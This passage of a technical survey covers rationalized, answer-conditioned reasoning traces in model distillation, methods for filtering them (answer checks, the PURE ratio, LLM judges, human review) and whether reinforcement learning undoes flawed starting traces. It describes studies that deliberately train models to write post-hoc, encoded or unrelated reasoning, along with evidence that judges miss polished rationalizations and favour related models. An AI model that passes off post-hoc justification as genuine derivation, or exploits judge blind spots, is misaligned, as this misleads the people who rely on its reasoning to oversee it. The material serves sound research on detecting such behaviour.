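Peng and colleagues had two judge models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rate 500 traces per method. In one pass, each judge received only the question and the trace and rated how well the trace worked as a derivation. In another, it also received the answer and rated how much the trace seemed to depend on the answer.

| Method | Derivation, Claude | Derivation, GPT | Dependence, Claude | Dependence, GPT |
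|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.38 | 3.58 | 3.56 | 4.48 |
| Hide the answer | 4.44 | 3.69 | 3.59 | 4.38 |
| SSR | 4.62 | 4.11 | 3.45 | 4.16 |
| SSR-D | 4.74 | 4.41 | 2.70 | 3.04 |

Both judges rated SSR above the ordinary prompt and SSR-D above everything else, which supports the ranking from the anchoring scores without relying on the same formulas. Their ratings do not support the claim that hiding the answer makes dependence worse. Claude rated it 0.03 higher and GPT 0.10 lower, and both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

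The judges' dependence ratings for the same set of ordinary traces also differed, at 3.56 and 4.48. Some of these traces were easy to recognize as rationalizations. One included the statement that its reasoning "aligns perfectly with the structure and content of the assistant's provided response". A subtler rationalization might get a good rating, because the judges could assess only how answer-driven a trace looked.

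### How much of the loss on AIME comes from rationalization

Peng and colleagues tested whether training on less anchored traces produces better student models. They generated traces for 100,000 LMArena questions and fine-tuned Qwen3 models on them. The table gives the results on two benchmarks unlike the training data.

| Training traces | GPQA-Diamond, 8B | AIME 2025, 8B | GPQA-Diamond, 32B | AIME 2025, 32B |
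|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58.1 | 70.0 | 64.1 | 73.3 |
| Ordinary prompt | 49.5 | 33.3 | 60.6 | 56.7 |
| Hide the answer | 51.0 | 35.0 | 60.1 | 52.5 |
| Hide the answer, stronger wording | 51.2 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 49.2 |
| SSR | 53.2 | 40.0 | 62.7 | 56.7 |
| SSR-D | 56.6 | 44.2 | 65.2 | 59.2 |

Training on ordinary answer-conditioned traces cut the smaller model's AIME score from 70.0% to 33.3%. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that rationalized traces teach bad reasoning. SSR-D did better, at 44.2%, but recovered only about 30% of the loss.

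Part of the fall comes from a change of domain. The training questions were ordinary chat requests, and the researchers concede that they lacked competition-level mathematics. A model can lose skill at hard mathematics after four epochs of unrelated training even if every trace is sound. The traces were probably also short. Those in the anchoring analysis averaged under 400 tokens, while a reasoning model may write thousands on an AIME problem.

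The experiment can't separate these causes because every trained group saw answer-conditioned traces, and there was no comparison group trained on unaided traces for the same chat questions and then tested on AIME. The 25.8 points that SSR-D still lost may come from the domain, the length, or anchoring that SSR-D did not remove. The method of writing the traces accounts for at most the remaining 10.9 points, a little over three problems on a 30-problem exam. SSR alone gained two problems over the ordinary prompt for the smaller model and none for the larger.

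SSR-D is also a less clean comparison than SSR, because it changes both the traces and the way the student trains on them. As the paper writes them, the student's two training losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_S = -\log p_\theta(S^* \mid Q, A), \qquad \mathcal{L}_R = -\log p_\theta(R^* \mid Q, A, S^*)$$

where S* and R* are the teacher's skeleton and trace. Both still condition on the answer, which the student won't have at test time. This makes it hard to credit all of SSR-D's advantage to a closer match between training and use.

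On chat questions, showing the teacher the answer lowered the student's scores modestly. In a test on 16,000 questions, a student trained on unaided traces scored 45.2 on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and one trained on ordinary answer-conditioned traces scored 44.0. With a different teacher, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. Students trained on SSR's well-structured answer-conditioned traces scored 48.2 and 39.6, higher than those trained on unaided traces from the same teachers. However, open-ended requests have many acceptable responses, so a student can write a good one without reproducing the reference.

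The matched experiments by Kim and colleagues and in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought* are more informative here. They are strong evidence that aided traces can harm a student within one domain, but it remains unknown how much of the fall that Peng and colleagues observed has the same cause.

### Models trained to reason post hoc

Researchers can also study rationalization by producing it on purpose. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think on three kinds of puzzle: making a string of 0s and 1s alternate, calculating dates, and finding the largest island in a grid. They chose these puzzles because another model, Qwen3-4B, solved fewer than 20% of them without written reasoning but more than 90% with it.

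They trained four versions of the model, each on 5,000 examples per puzzle:

- A healthy baseline learned from verified reasoning traces.
- A post-hoc model learned from the same traces, but its prompt gave the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to justify it.
- An encoded model learned from traces in which a fixed code replaced numbers and key terms.
- An internalized model learned to write reasoning about an unrelated puzzle before giving the right answer.

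The post-hoc model's training traces were sound, since they were the same as the baseline's. They count as post-hoc only because the answer was already in the prompt. Nobody could tell the two training sets apart by reading the traces alone, and the traces would be equally suitable for training a student.

The researchers therefore tested how the answer depends on the trace. Their Necessity metric compares the probability of the answer after the trace, p_orig, with its probability when the model must answer without one, p_nec:

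$$\text{Nec} = \frac{\log p_{\text{orig}} - \log p_{\text{nec}}}{-\left(\log p_{\text{orig}} + \log p_{\text{nec}}\right)}$$

If the probability is 0.95 with the trace and 0.18 without it, the score is 0.94. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.94, the trace made little difference and the score is 0.09. But the score can overstate the trace's effect when both probabilities are close to 1. With 0.999 and 0.99, it is 0.82, even though the trace added less than one percentage point.

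Two companion metrics use the same kind of comparison. Paraphrasability replaces the trace with a rewording that keeps its meaning, and Substantivity replaces it with reasoning about an unrelated puzzle. In the experiments, Necessity identified the post-hoc model on all three puzzles, and its difference from the baseline grew during training. Paraphrasability identified the encoded model, although the signal weakened later in training, and Substantivity identified the internalized model.

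Necessity's success is less impressive than it sounds, because the post-hoc model still had the correct answer in its prompt after the researchers removed the trace and could simply copy it. *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (2026) warns about this problem in a study of tutoring models that can see an answer key. Unless the test hides the key, it may measure the model's continued access to the answer instead of what the trace contributes.

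Necessity also can't be used to screen teacher traces for training a student, because it measures whether a particular model needs its trace to produce an answer, not whether the steps support that answer. A student trained on rationalized traces may depend entirely on its own bad reasoning, and would then score high on necessity.

Reasoning written after the answer can also be useful if the model presents it openly as a justification. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, told models to state their answer immediately and then justify it. This improved accuracy over answering directly in about 85% of 117 model and benchmark combinations. Llama-3.3-70B rose from 19.8% to 28.7% on AMC 8, a mathematics contest for younger students. The justification comes too late to affect the answer, so the instruction to provide one must have changed how the model chose its answer.

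Sin and colleagues also fine-tuned models on justifications alone, with the answer in the context and no loss on the answer itself, and this usually brought a further gain. The training matched how the model is used, because its own answer is already in the context when it writes a justification. A cold start on rationalized traces lacks this match because the student has to write the same kind of reasoning before it has an answer.

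## Filtering traces, from answer checks to a second model

A flawed trace reaches the student only if it passes the developer's filters. Most developers use several, starting with rules that a program applies to every trace. Some also have a second language model or a person read the reasoning. Each filter checks for a particular fault, so a trace can pass most of them even if its reasoning doesn't support its answer.

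| Filter | What it removes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer match or execution | Traces with a wrong result | Lucky guesses, copied answers, errors that cancel |
| Format and language rules | Missing tags, mixed languages, unfinished traces | Any fault in the argument |
| Repetition check | Loops and repeated paragraphs | An error that appears only once |
| Leak scan | Open references to a supplied answer | An answer that shaped the steps silently |
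| Likelihood score | Abrupt or improbable steps | Flawed steps that read smoothly |
| Judge | Steps that do not follow | Persuasive errors and missing steps |
| Human review | Errors that a careful reader notices | Most of the dataset, because reading is slow |

*Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) describes a typical set of rules that take little compute, applied to traces from a teacher model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The researchers discarded responses longer than the student's training limit, counting length in the student's tokens because two models may split the same text differently. They also removed responses that contained tool calls, lacked a trace or a final answer, or were repetitive, which was more common at low temperatures with this teacher. About 435,000 responses remained.

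Such rules can also skew the data. A length limit, for example, removes more traces from problems that take a long time to solve.

A leak scan takes just as little compute. It searches traces for phrases such as "the reference answer is", and is useful mainly for answer-conditioned traces. If the teacher follows an instruction to hide the answer, its traces will pass the scan easily, but Peng and colleagues found that such instructions barely reduce the answer's influence.

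### Qwen3's published criteria

For Qwen3's cold start, Alibaba filtered the questions before it filtered the traces. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct removed questions that were hard to verify, such as those with several parts or requests for general writing. It also labelled each question by subject so that Alibaba could keep the subjects in balance. QwQ-32B then wrote several responses to each remaining question, and Alibaba removed those that

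1. ended in a wrong answer;
2. repeated themselves substantially;
3. were clearly guesses without adequate reasoning;
4. had a trace and a summary that did not agree;
5. mixed languages or changed style inappropriately;
6. looked too similar to questions set aside for validation.

The third criterion comes closest to filtering for valid reasoning, but it covers only visible guesswork, so a guess presented as a derivation would pass. The fourth catches responses whose summary differs from the trace's conclusion, but not those that make the same mistake in both. The account gives no thresholds or removal counts and doesn't specify whether a program, a model or a person decided what counted as guesswork.

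When QwQ-32B, the teacher model, kept failing on a question, human annotators assessed its responses. This can reveal a wrong stored answer or a faulty checker, which an automatic filter would count as the teacher's failure.

*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes similar response filters for a model that also takes images. For visual mathematics, Alibaba also dropped questions that a text model could solve without the picture. Even a sound trace for such a question can teach the student to ignore the image.

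*OpenThoughts* (2025), a project on data for reasoning models, also used language models to choose questions. It kept the programming questions that GPT-4o-mini rated most difficult, and the mathematics and science questions to which a model wrote the longest responses. The best filter improved results over a random choice by an average of 4% in mathematics and 6% in programming. But a teacher model is more likely to guess on hard questions, so its traces need more filtering.

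### How many guesses an answer check lets through

Suppose a teacher model knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. It gets 55% of the questions right (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25). The answer check keeps the traces for all of these correct answers, and 27% of the kept traces (0.15/0.55) are guesses.

The share depends on how many answers are possible and how many attempts the teacher gets at each question. The table assumes that guesses are independent and that the developer keeps the first correct trace for each question.

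| Possible answers | Guesses among kept traces, one attempt | Guesses among kept traces, up to four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 58% |
| 4 | 27% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.15% | 0.6% |

An AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so guesses hardly ever pass. When a question has few possible answers, extra attempts make lucky guesses a bigger problem, because they mostly add questions that the teacher model can only guess at. A real teacher often repeats the same wrong guess, so the last column is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

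Some pipelines come close to these conditions. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to classify documents and explain its decisions. One task was to predict from a discharge summary whether a hospital patient would be readmitted. The teacher model followed a written rulebook that the method had learned from labelled cases, and had up to four attempts at each case. The researchers kept the teacher's first trace with the right label and did not otherwise check the reasoning.

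With only two labels, a teacher guessing at random would get the right one within four attempts 94% of the time. The rulebook alone gave a macro-F1 of 0.597 on the readmission task, so the task was hard enough that some correct labels probably came from luck. (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and macro-F1 averages it over the labels.) The student's macro-F1 still rose to 0.620 after supervised training and 0.652 after reinforcement learning, but those scores measure only its labels, not whether its explanations are sound.

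### Repairing failed traces with HEAL

*HEAL* combines answer hints with a likelihood filter, and its researchers tested what the filter contributes. They began with 919 AIME problems from past years and Qwen3-32B as the teacher. In a preliminary test, that model had failed all 64 attempts on about 13% of the AIME 2025 problems, so more sampling alone looked inefficient. The method works as follows:

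1. The teacher makes 30 attempts at each problem without the answer. The developer keeps the correct ones.
2. If fewer than 15 attempts succeed, the teacher makes 30 more with the correct answer in its prompt.
3. If no more than one of the original attempts succeeded, the developer also takes 10 failed traces, finds a likely point of failure in each, and has the teacher write 20 new continuations from there with the answer in view.
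4. A filter called PURE removes the most suspicious fifth of the traces from steps 2 and 3.
5. The student trains on the unaided traces, then on these plus the hinted ones, and finally on all three kinds.

To find the point of failure, the researchers measure the teacher's average entropy over the tokens in each step of the failed trace. If H(s_t) is the entropy of step t and the trace has L steps, the cut comes at

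$$t^* = \arg\max_{1 < t < L/3}\left[H(s_t) - H(s_{t-1})\right] - 1$$

The cut is made one step before the largest rise in uncertainty. The search for this point covers only the first third of the trace, on the theory that an early planning mistake ruins everything after it. The teacher keeps the text before the cut, so each repaired trace begins with part of a real attempt made without seeing the answer.

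### The PURE ratio

PURE looks for steps that are surprising in themselves and suddenly make the answer obvious. For a question q with correct answer a, each step s_t gets the ratio

$$R_t = \frac{\text{PPL}(s_t \mid q, s_{<t})}{\text{NLL}(a \mid q, s_{\le t}) + \epsilon}$$

The numerator is the perplexity of the step, which is 1 if the teacher gives every token a probability of 1, and 6 if it gives every token a probability of 1/6. The denominator is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer after the step, which is near zero when the teacher gives that answer a probability close to 1. The constant ε, set to 0.01, prevents division by zero. The teacher calculates both quantities without the hint in its prompt.

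In the garden problem, the rationalized trace states sides of 4 and 9 without deriving them. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the ratio for this step and three others.

| Step | Perplexity | Uncertainty about the answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the first equation | 1.5 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Derive the sides from the perimeter | 1.2 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Announce the sides without deriving them | 6 | 0.05 | 100 |
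| Check an area already derived | 1.2 | 0.001 | 109 |

The developer scores each trace by its highest peak, excluding the last two steps, where the answer normally appears. They then drop the 20% of traces with the highest scores.

The last row shows a weakness. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so once the answer is nearly certain, even an ordinary step has a ratio of about 100. A sound trace that reaches the answer early and continues with a long check can score as badly as a shortcut. PURE can also miss a rationalization that moves towards the answer in small, predictable steps.

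### What the filter added

The final dataset had 5,777 unaided traces, 1,108 hinted ones and 2,544 repaired ones. The method uses only SFT, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table shows results for one student, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The average covers AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and GPQA.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.17 | 40.62 |
| Rejection sampling, 30 attempts | 32.92 | 49.33 |
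| Rejection sampling, same number of attempts as the full method | 34.17 | 51.12 |
| Full method | 53.96 | 58.90 |
| Full method, random cuts | 50.21 | 56.10 |
| Full method, without PURE | 42.08 | 54.15 |
| Full method, without local repair | 42.29 | 54.40 |
| Full method, without staged training | 43.33 | 54.67 |

Without PURE, the AIME 2024 score fell by 11.9 points, or between three and four problems on a 30-problem exam. The loss was 4.0 points on AIME 2025, 2.2 on MATH-500 and 1.6 on GPQA. Scores fell on all five benchmarks, which makes the effect more credible, but the drop on AIME 2024 was unusually large.

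Removing PURE also adds roughly 900 traces to the training set. The ablation has no run with a random fifth of the traces removed, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from which traces PURE removes. To audit the traces, the researchers drew 30 at random from each of six groups and asked GPT-5.4 to classify the reasoning. Traces counted as "problematic" if they contained a substantial error or relied on the supplied answer.

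| Group | Valid | Minor gap | Invalid | Shortcut | Problematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 25 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hinted, before PURE | 21 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Hinted, after PURE | 25 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Repaired, before PURE | 17 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Repaired, after PURE | 23 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Rejected by PURE | 8 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 17 |

Rejected traces were problematic far more often than retained ones (17 cases against 2 or 3), and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement within the repaired group, from 8 in 30 to 3 in 30, is less certain. If the filter had no effect, two samples of this size would differ by at least that much about 18% of the time.

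The figures for repaired traces also fit together poorly. If PURE removed a fifth of these traces, and 17 in 30 of the removed ones were problematic, the rate of problematic traces should have fallen only to about 6 in 30. This is a rough check because the rejected sample may mix hinted and repaired traces, but the true improvement may well be smaller than the audit suggests.

PURE also rejected good traces. GPT-5.4 rated 13 of the 30 rejected traces as acceptable, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 61%. These traces came from the hardest problems, where generating replacements takes the most compute. The researchers call PURE a heuristic, not a step-level verifier, which seems right.

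### What a judge reads and returns

A judge's verdict depends on the material in its prompt, the instructions about what to look for and the form the verdict must take. *Fin-R1* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used a judge to build a training set for a financial reasoning model. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used several models to look for errors in the same trace. The table compares their prompts with the one from the audit above.

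| Source | The judge reads | It looks for | It returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HEAL* | Problem, reference answer, trace, final answer | Whether the trace derives the answer or rationalizes it | One of four categories, with evidence and a confidence level |
| Liu and colleagues | Trace, reference answer, task instructions | Seven qualities, including consistency and relevance | 1 if the trace has all seven, otherwise 0 |
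| Wang and colleagues | Problem, trace in numbered steps, final solution | Errors specific to this trace | A list of errors, each with its step, severity and a quotation |

A reference answer can help a judge detect when a trace introduces the target result too early. It can also make the judge lenient, because it can check that the conclusion is right before it reads the argument. Without the reference, the judge has to assess each step on its merits, which is harder but closer to what a validity filter should do. A developer can ask for separate ratings with and without the answer, as Peng and colleagues did.

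A single 0 or 1 from the judge model is easy to apply to 60,000 traces, but it comes with no explanation that a person could check. If the judge instead lists errors by step number, a person can confirm or overrule its verdict without reading the whole trace.

### A financial dataset with two uses of a judge

Liu and colleagues collected financial questions in Chinese and English, from exam problems to questions about company reports, and had DeepSeek-R1 write a trace and an answer for each. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then acted as a judge in two ways.

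The filtering first compared answers. Exact matching was enough for objective questions, but a model had to judge whether other answers matched in meaning. The researchers tested five versions of the model's prompt on 100 questions, ran each version five times, and compared the verdicts with human labels. Even on this simple task, the error rate ranged from 0.4% to 9.6% depending on the prompt. Adding the original question to the best prompt raised its error rate from 0.4% to 8.0%, possibly because the extra text interfered with the comparison.

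The judge then scored the reasoning behind the correct answers on seven criteria:

1. The steps are consistent and lead to the correct answer.
2. The trace shares terms with the reference answer, the more the better.
3. It has at least three steps.
4. Its logic agrees with the reference answer, without major errors or omissions.
5. It avoids repetition.
6. It is relevant to the financial task.
7. It follows the task instructions.

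A trace needed all seven points to stay in the dataset. Two of the criteria address validity, but the second rewards something close to lexical anchoring, which Peng and colleagues treat as a sign of rationalization. DeepSeek-R1 wrote its traces without seeing the answer, so overlap is weaker evidence of rationalization here, but the same rubric would favour rationalized traces if the teacher had seen the answer.

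The prompt also has no field for the question. The judge can't check whether the reasoning used the figures in the question correctly unless the trace restates them.

The researchers compared this judge's scores with human scores on only 20 traces. The judge agreed closely with the humans, and more closely than GPT-4o did, but 20 traces are too few to establish a low error rate, especially if few of them were flawed.

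After filtering, 60,091 examples remained, more than half of them on tasks that involve no complex reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the data and then applied GRPO. The resulting model averaged 75.2 on financial benchmarks, more than 17 points above other models of its size. This is a strong result for the whole pipeline, but it doesn't show how much the reasoning filter contributed.

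### What an imperfect judge leaves behind

A judge doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Take 1,000 traces with correct answers, of which 27% are unsound, as in the four-option example. A judge that catches 80% of the unsound traces and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones gives this result:

| | Before the judge | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound | 270 | 216 | 54 |
| Sound | 730 | 73 | 657 |
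| Total | 1,000 | 289 | 711 |

The unsound share falls from 27% to 54/711, or 7.6%. In general, if u is the unsound share, d the rate at which the judge catches unsound traces and f the rate at which it rejects sound ones, the share left is

$$\frac{u(1-d)}{u(1-d) + (1-u)(1-f)}$$

A second judge with the same error rates would reduce it to 1.8%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. If both judges miss the same 54 traces, the second won't remove any of them.

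### How often judges miss flaws and invent them

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) measured both kinds of error. They took 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and had a model replace one step in the middle of each with a plausible but illogical version. Judges then assessed either the replaced step along with the text before it, or the whole trace. The researchers also ran the judges on the original solutions to count false alarms.

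The last column applies the whole-trace rates to the 1,000 traces above.

| Judge | Flawed steps caught | Sound steps rejected | Flawed traces caught | Sound traces rejected | Result for 1,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 358 kept, 8.1% unsound |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 401 kept, 7.8% unsound |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 451 kept, 3.5% unsound |

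On single steps, two of the three judges come close to or beat the rates in the illustration. On whole traces, they reject 40% to 55% of the sound ones. A judge has more chances to object when it reads more steps. GPT-4.1 would discard nearly two thirds of the data, and the share of unsound traces in what remained would still be slightly higher than with the judge in the illustration. These are older models, and some of the false alarms may be real errors that the annotators overlooked, but a developer who counts only the flaws each judge catches would badly overrate all three.

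The judges were worse at noticing missing reasoning. Mittal and Arike deleted 10% to 70% of the steps in the middle of each solution and asked the judges to score its completeness from 0 to 4. Even with 70% of those steps gone, the scores averaged about 3. This weakness matters a great deal for rationalized traces because their main fault is often a missing derivation, as in the garden example.

Newer judges do better, though not uniformly. Wang and colleagues tested several on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to competition problems in which humans labeled every step. Their main score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed steps caught and the share of correct steps passed. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7; it passed about 90% of the correct steps but caught only 62.5% of the flawed ones. The best openly available model scored 69.4.

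The Hard2Verify solutions have about nine steps each. DeltaBench contains much longer traces from several fields, and Opus 4.6 scored 58.4 on it, compared with about 50 for flagging steps by coin toss. Cold-start traces are closer in length to DeltaBench's, so judges may be least reliable on the text that developers most need them to check.

False alarms also make it harder to estimate how many traces with correct answers are flawed. Wang and colleagues ran a panel of four judges on 1,920 traces that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super wrote for AIME 2026. The panel flagged at least a minor flaw in 372 of the 384 traces with wrong answers, and in 505 of the 1,536 with correct ones. About a third of the correct-answer traces may therefore be flawed, but some flags are surely mistaken, and a long trace can include an error that the model later corrects.

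### Fluent reasoning, correct answers and familiar text

A reasoning trace can lead a judge to accept an answer it would otherwise reject. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked LLM judges whether answers to factual questions were correct, with and without the reasoning. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and only 23.2% were correct.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, no trace | Wrong answers accepted, with trace | Correct answers rejected, no trace | Correct answers rejected, with trace |
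|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Qwen3-8B, used as a judge, approved 57.8% of answers when it wasn't shown the reasoning and 88.0% when it was. The stronger judges used the reasoning to find mistakes, but they also became much more likely to reject correct answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning instead, all the judges became more likely to accept wrong answers.

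The researchers then inserted true but irrelevant facts into the traces, which made nearly all the judges more likely to reject an answer. Inserting false statements strengthened the effect. So the judges do respond to false statements, but they also penalize a trace just for reading badly. This favors a polished rationalization over a sound trace with the usual detours.

These tests concern whether an answer is right, which a developer with stored answers already knows. The opposite error, where a judge ignores broken reasoning because the final result is correct, is more relevant to filtering. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this among known judge biases as "fallacy oversight". A judge can make this mistake on any trace that has passed an answer check.

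Judges may also favour text from related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families make 9,312 comparisons of one another's responses to general chat prompts. No model judged its own output. Each family's responses got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges, and controls for quality did not remove the difference.

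Familiarity probably explains part of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. They assigned that text about twice the probability per token, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. *Play Favorites* (2025) found a similar preference in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama or Mistral ones, so the size of the bias varies between families. Neither study tested decisions to keep or reject a reasoning trace. Still, the bias is a good reason not to have a Qwen model judge a Qwen teacher's traces if a comparable judge from another family is available.

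A more capable judge reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of the two responses changed Qwen3-1.7B's preference in 32% of comparisons. For the strongest judges in the study, which were MiniMax models, it changed the preference in 12% to 15%.

### Using more than one reading

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that majority voting among several judges does not reliably correct their errors, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that voting on individual steps made results worse, because different judges flag different flaws and few errors get a majority. The vote caught only 38% to 63% of the flawed steps.

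Pooling the judges' findings worked much better. Each judge first reads the trace alone and lists its errors. The judges then debate the combined list. Another model moderates the debate and reads the discussion but not the trace. Three copies of the openly available gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3 on Hard2Verify this way, 13 points above the best single copy. Judging the 200 solutions cost $12.35, while having Opus 4.6 read them once cost $79.13.

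Most of the gain came from the judges' separate readings, not the debate. Taking every error that any judge reported did about as well as the debate, and did better in two of six panels. For a filter, the debate's main benefit is a shorter list of errors without duplicates or contradictions. The researchers chose open models partly because the terms of use for leading closed models generally restrict using them to train other models.

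A developer can also use a judge's comments to replace a trace instead of discarding it. Wang and colleagues had Nemotron 3 Super make a new attempt for each of the 877 traces in which the panel had found a flaw. These traces covered at most 30 AIME problems, each of which the model had attempted 64 times. Of the flagged traces, 57.6% had ended in the correct answer. The new attempts reached it 71.2% of the time when the feedback only identified the faulty steps, and 76.2% when it also described each fault. The experiment didn't include a retry without feedback, so part of the rise may come from a second attempt alone. But the comments don't have to include the answer, so this method could recover some hard problems with less risk of rationalization than a hint. Yu and colleagues describe a related method, SPOT, in which a stronger teacher corrects faulty steps with as few edits as possible.

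### Where people still help

The Nemotron traces average about 13,000 tokens, or perhaps 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 40 minutes to read one, and longer to check the mathematics. Reading 1,000 would take about 650 hours, so human review of a whole dataset is realistic only for small cold-start datasets like DeepSeek's.

People also disagree with one another. In a study by Awuni and colleagues, two researchers compared 400 pairs of chat responses and gave the same verdict on 66.5% of them. Agreement should be higher on whether a mathematical step follows, but people will still sometimes disagree.

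Human time is better spent measuring how well the automatic filters work. If a person reads 59 randomly chosen traces from the final dataset and finds none unsound, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all traces in it are unsound. Reading them takes about 40 hours. A similar sample of rejected traces would show how much good material the filters discard, which the developer can't measure from the training data alone.

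## Whether reinforcement learning removes flaws in the starting traces

A model trained on flawed traces may give wrong answers, or right answers with reasoning that doesn't support them. Reinforcement learning usually corrects the wrong answers, at least on problems the model can sometimes solve. It often leaves the faulty reasoning in place, because a reward for the final answer doesn't depend on how the model reached it.

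### Accuracy after a cold start on wrong solutions

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) damaged a cold-start dataset in hundreds of ways, trained a model on each version, and then gave every model the same reinforcement learning. They used OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter base model, and math word problems from GSM8K.

The inserted errors are based on the model's own mistakes. The researchers ran GRPO after a minimal cold start, collected 601 wrong solutions and sorted them by hand. About 94% fitted at least one of six types. A program then inserted one such error into a correct solution and recalculated the later steps. In one problem, two-thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of those students have black hair, and 6 students have both. In the correct solution, 6 × 2 = 12 students have brown eyes and the class has 12 × 3/2 = 18 students.

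| Error | Damaged step | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalculation | 6 × 2 = 10.41722 | 15.626 |
| Invented number | 8 × 2 = 16 | 24 |
| Wrong operation | 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 | 72 |
| Right number in the wrong place | 2 × 3/2 = 3 | 3 |
| Extra step | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 | 108 |
| Missing step | 12 × 3 = 36 | 36 |

The researchers put the error in either the first or the last equation, and made the trace, the final answer, or both wrong. They damaged between 10% and 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points. That makes 6 × 2 × 3 × 10 = 360 settings, plus one with undamaged data. After four epochs of SFT, they trained each model with GRPO on the undamaged GSM8K problems. The scores are pass@2 on the test set.

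| Starting data | After SFT (%) | After GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No SFT | Not applicable | 35.00 |
| Undamaged solutions | 43.61 | 60.71 |
| All solutions damaged (average) | 13.80 | About 60 |
| 8 three-line traces with correct sums | Not given | 60.93 |
| 8 three-line traces with wrong sums | Not given | 69.30 |

GRPO brought the average to about 60% at every level of damage. The worst setting after GRPO scored only 1.83 points below the undamaged one, although the worst before GRPO had scored almost zero. Scores after SFT had almost no correlation with final scores, whereas Kang and colleagues found a moderate correlation in larger models. But most of the final scores here were so close together that there was little variation to predict.

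The three-line traces contain almost no reasoning. In one, the answer given for 655 + 115 is 26. Training on eight of them takes only eight updates at the batch size used. Yet nearly all the sets of such traces, which ranged from 8 to 256 examples, led to better final scores than any of the 361 settings. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the form of a solution from SFT and discovers the reasoning during reinforcement learning. They suspect that training on thousands of detailed solutions narrows the model's later exploration.

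The size of this advantage is uncertain. It's hard to see why wrong sums should prepare a model better than correct ones, so the 8.4-point gap between the two sets of eight examples is probably mostly chance. Formatting may also partly explain the low score for GRPO alone. The grader accepts an answer only after a particular marker, and the model trained without SFT wrote badly formatted solutions. With 32 attempts per problem instead of 2, that model solved 80.1% of the problems, and the others led it by less than 10 points.

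The conditions also favoured recovery. A pass@2 of 13.80% implies a success rate of about 7% per attempt, so if all problems were equally hard, about 45% of groups of eight would contain at least one correct attempt. GRPO then trained the model for 40,000 steps using reliable answers. Competition problems that the model almost never solves would be a much harder test.

Misra and colleagues suggest that developers may not need to filter strictly for correct intermediate steps. That is reasonable if the goal is accuracy on easy arithmetic. In 120 of the settings, the damaged examples paired a wrong trace with the right answer, so they would have passed an answer check, as rationalized traces do. Models trained on these examples recovered their accuracy, but Misra and colleagues graded only final answers, so the results don't show whether the models stopped writing wrong traces.

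### When the starting traces still matter

On some tasks, the starting traces must provide more than a readable format. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter base models on the number puzzle Countdown. With reinforcement learning alone, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Llama caught up after SFT on traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed checking and backtracking, and it did equally well when every solution in the training data was wrong. With traces of the same length containing placeholder text, it stayed at 30% to 35%. Llama therefore needed examples of how to search, even if those searches failed. The traces still have to match their questions, as Cai and colleagues showed by shuffling theirs.

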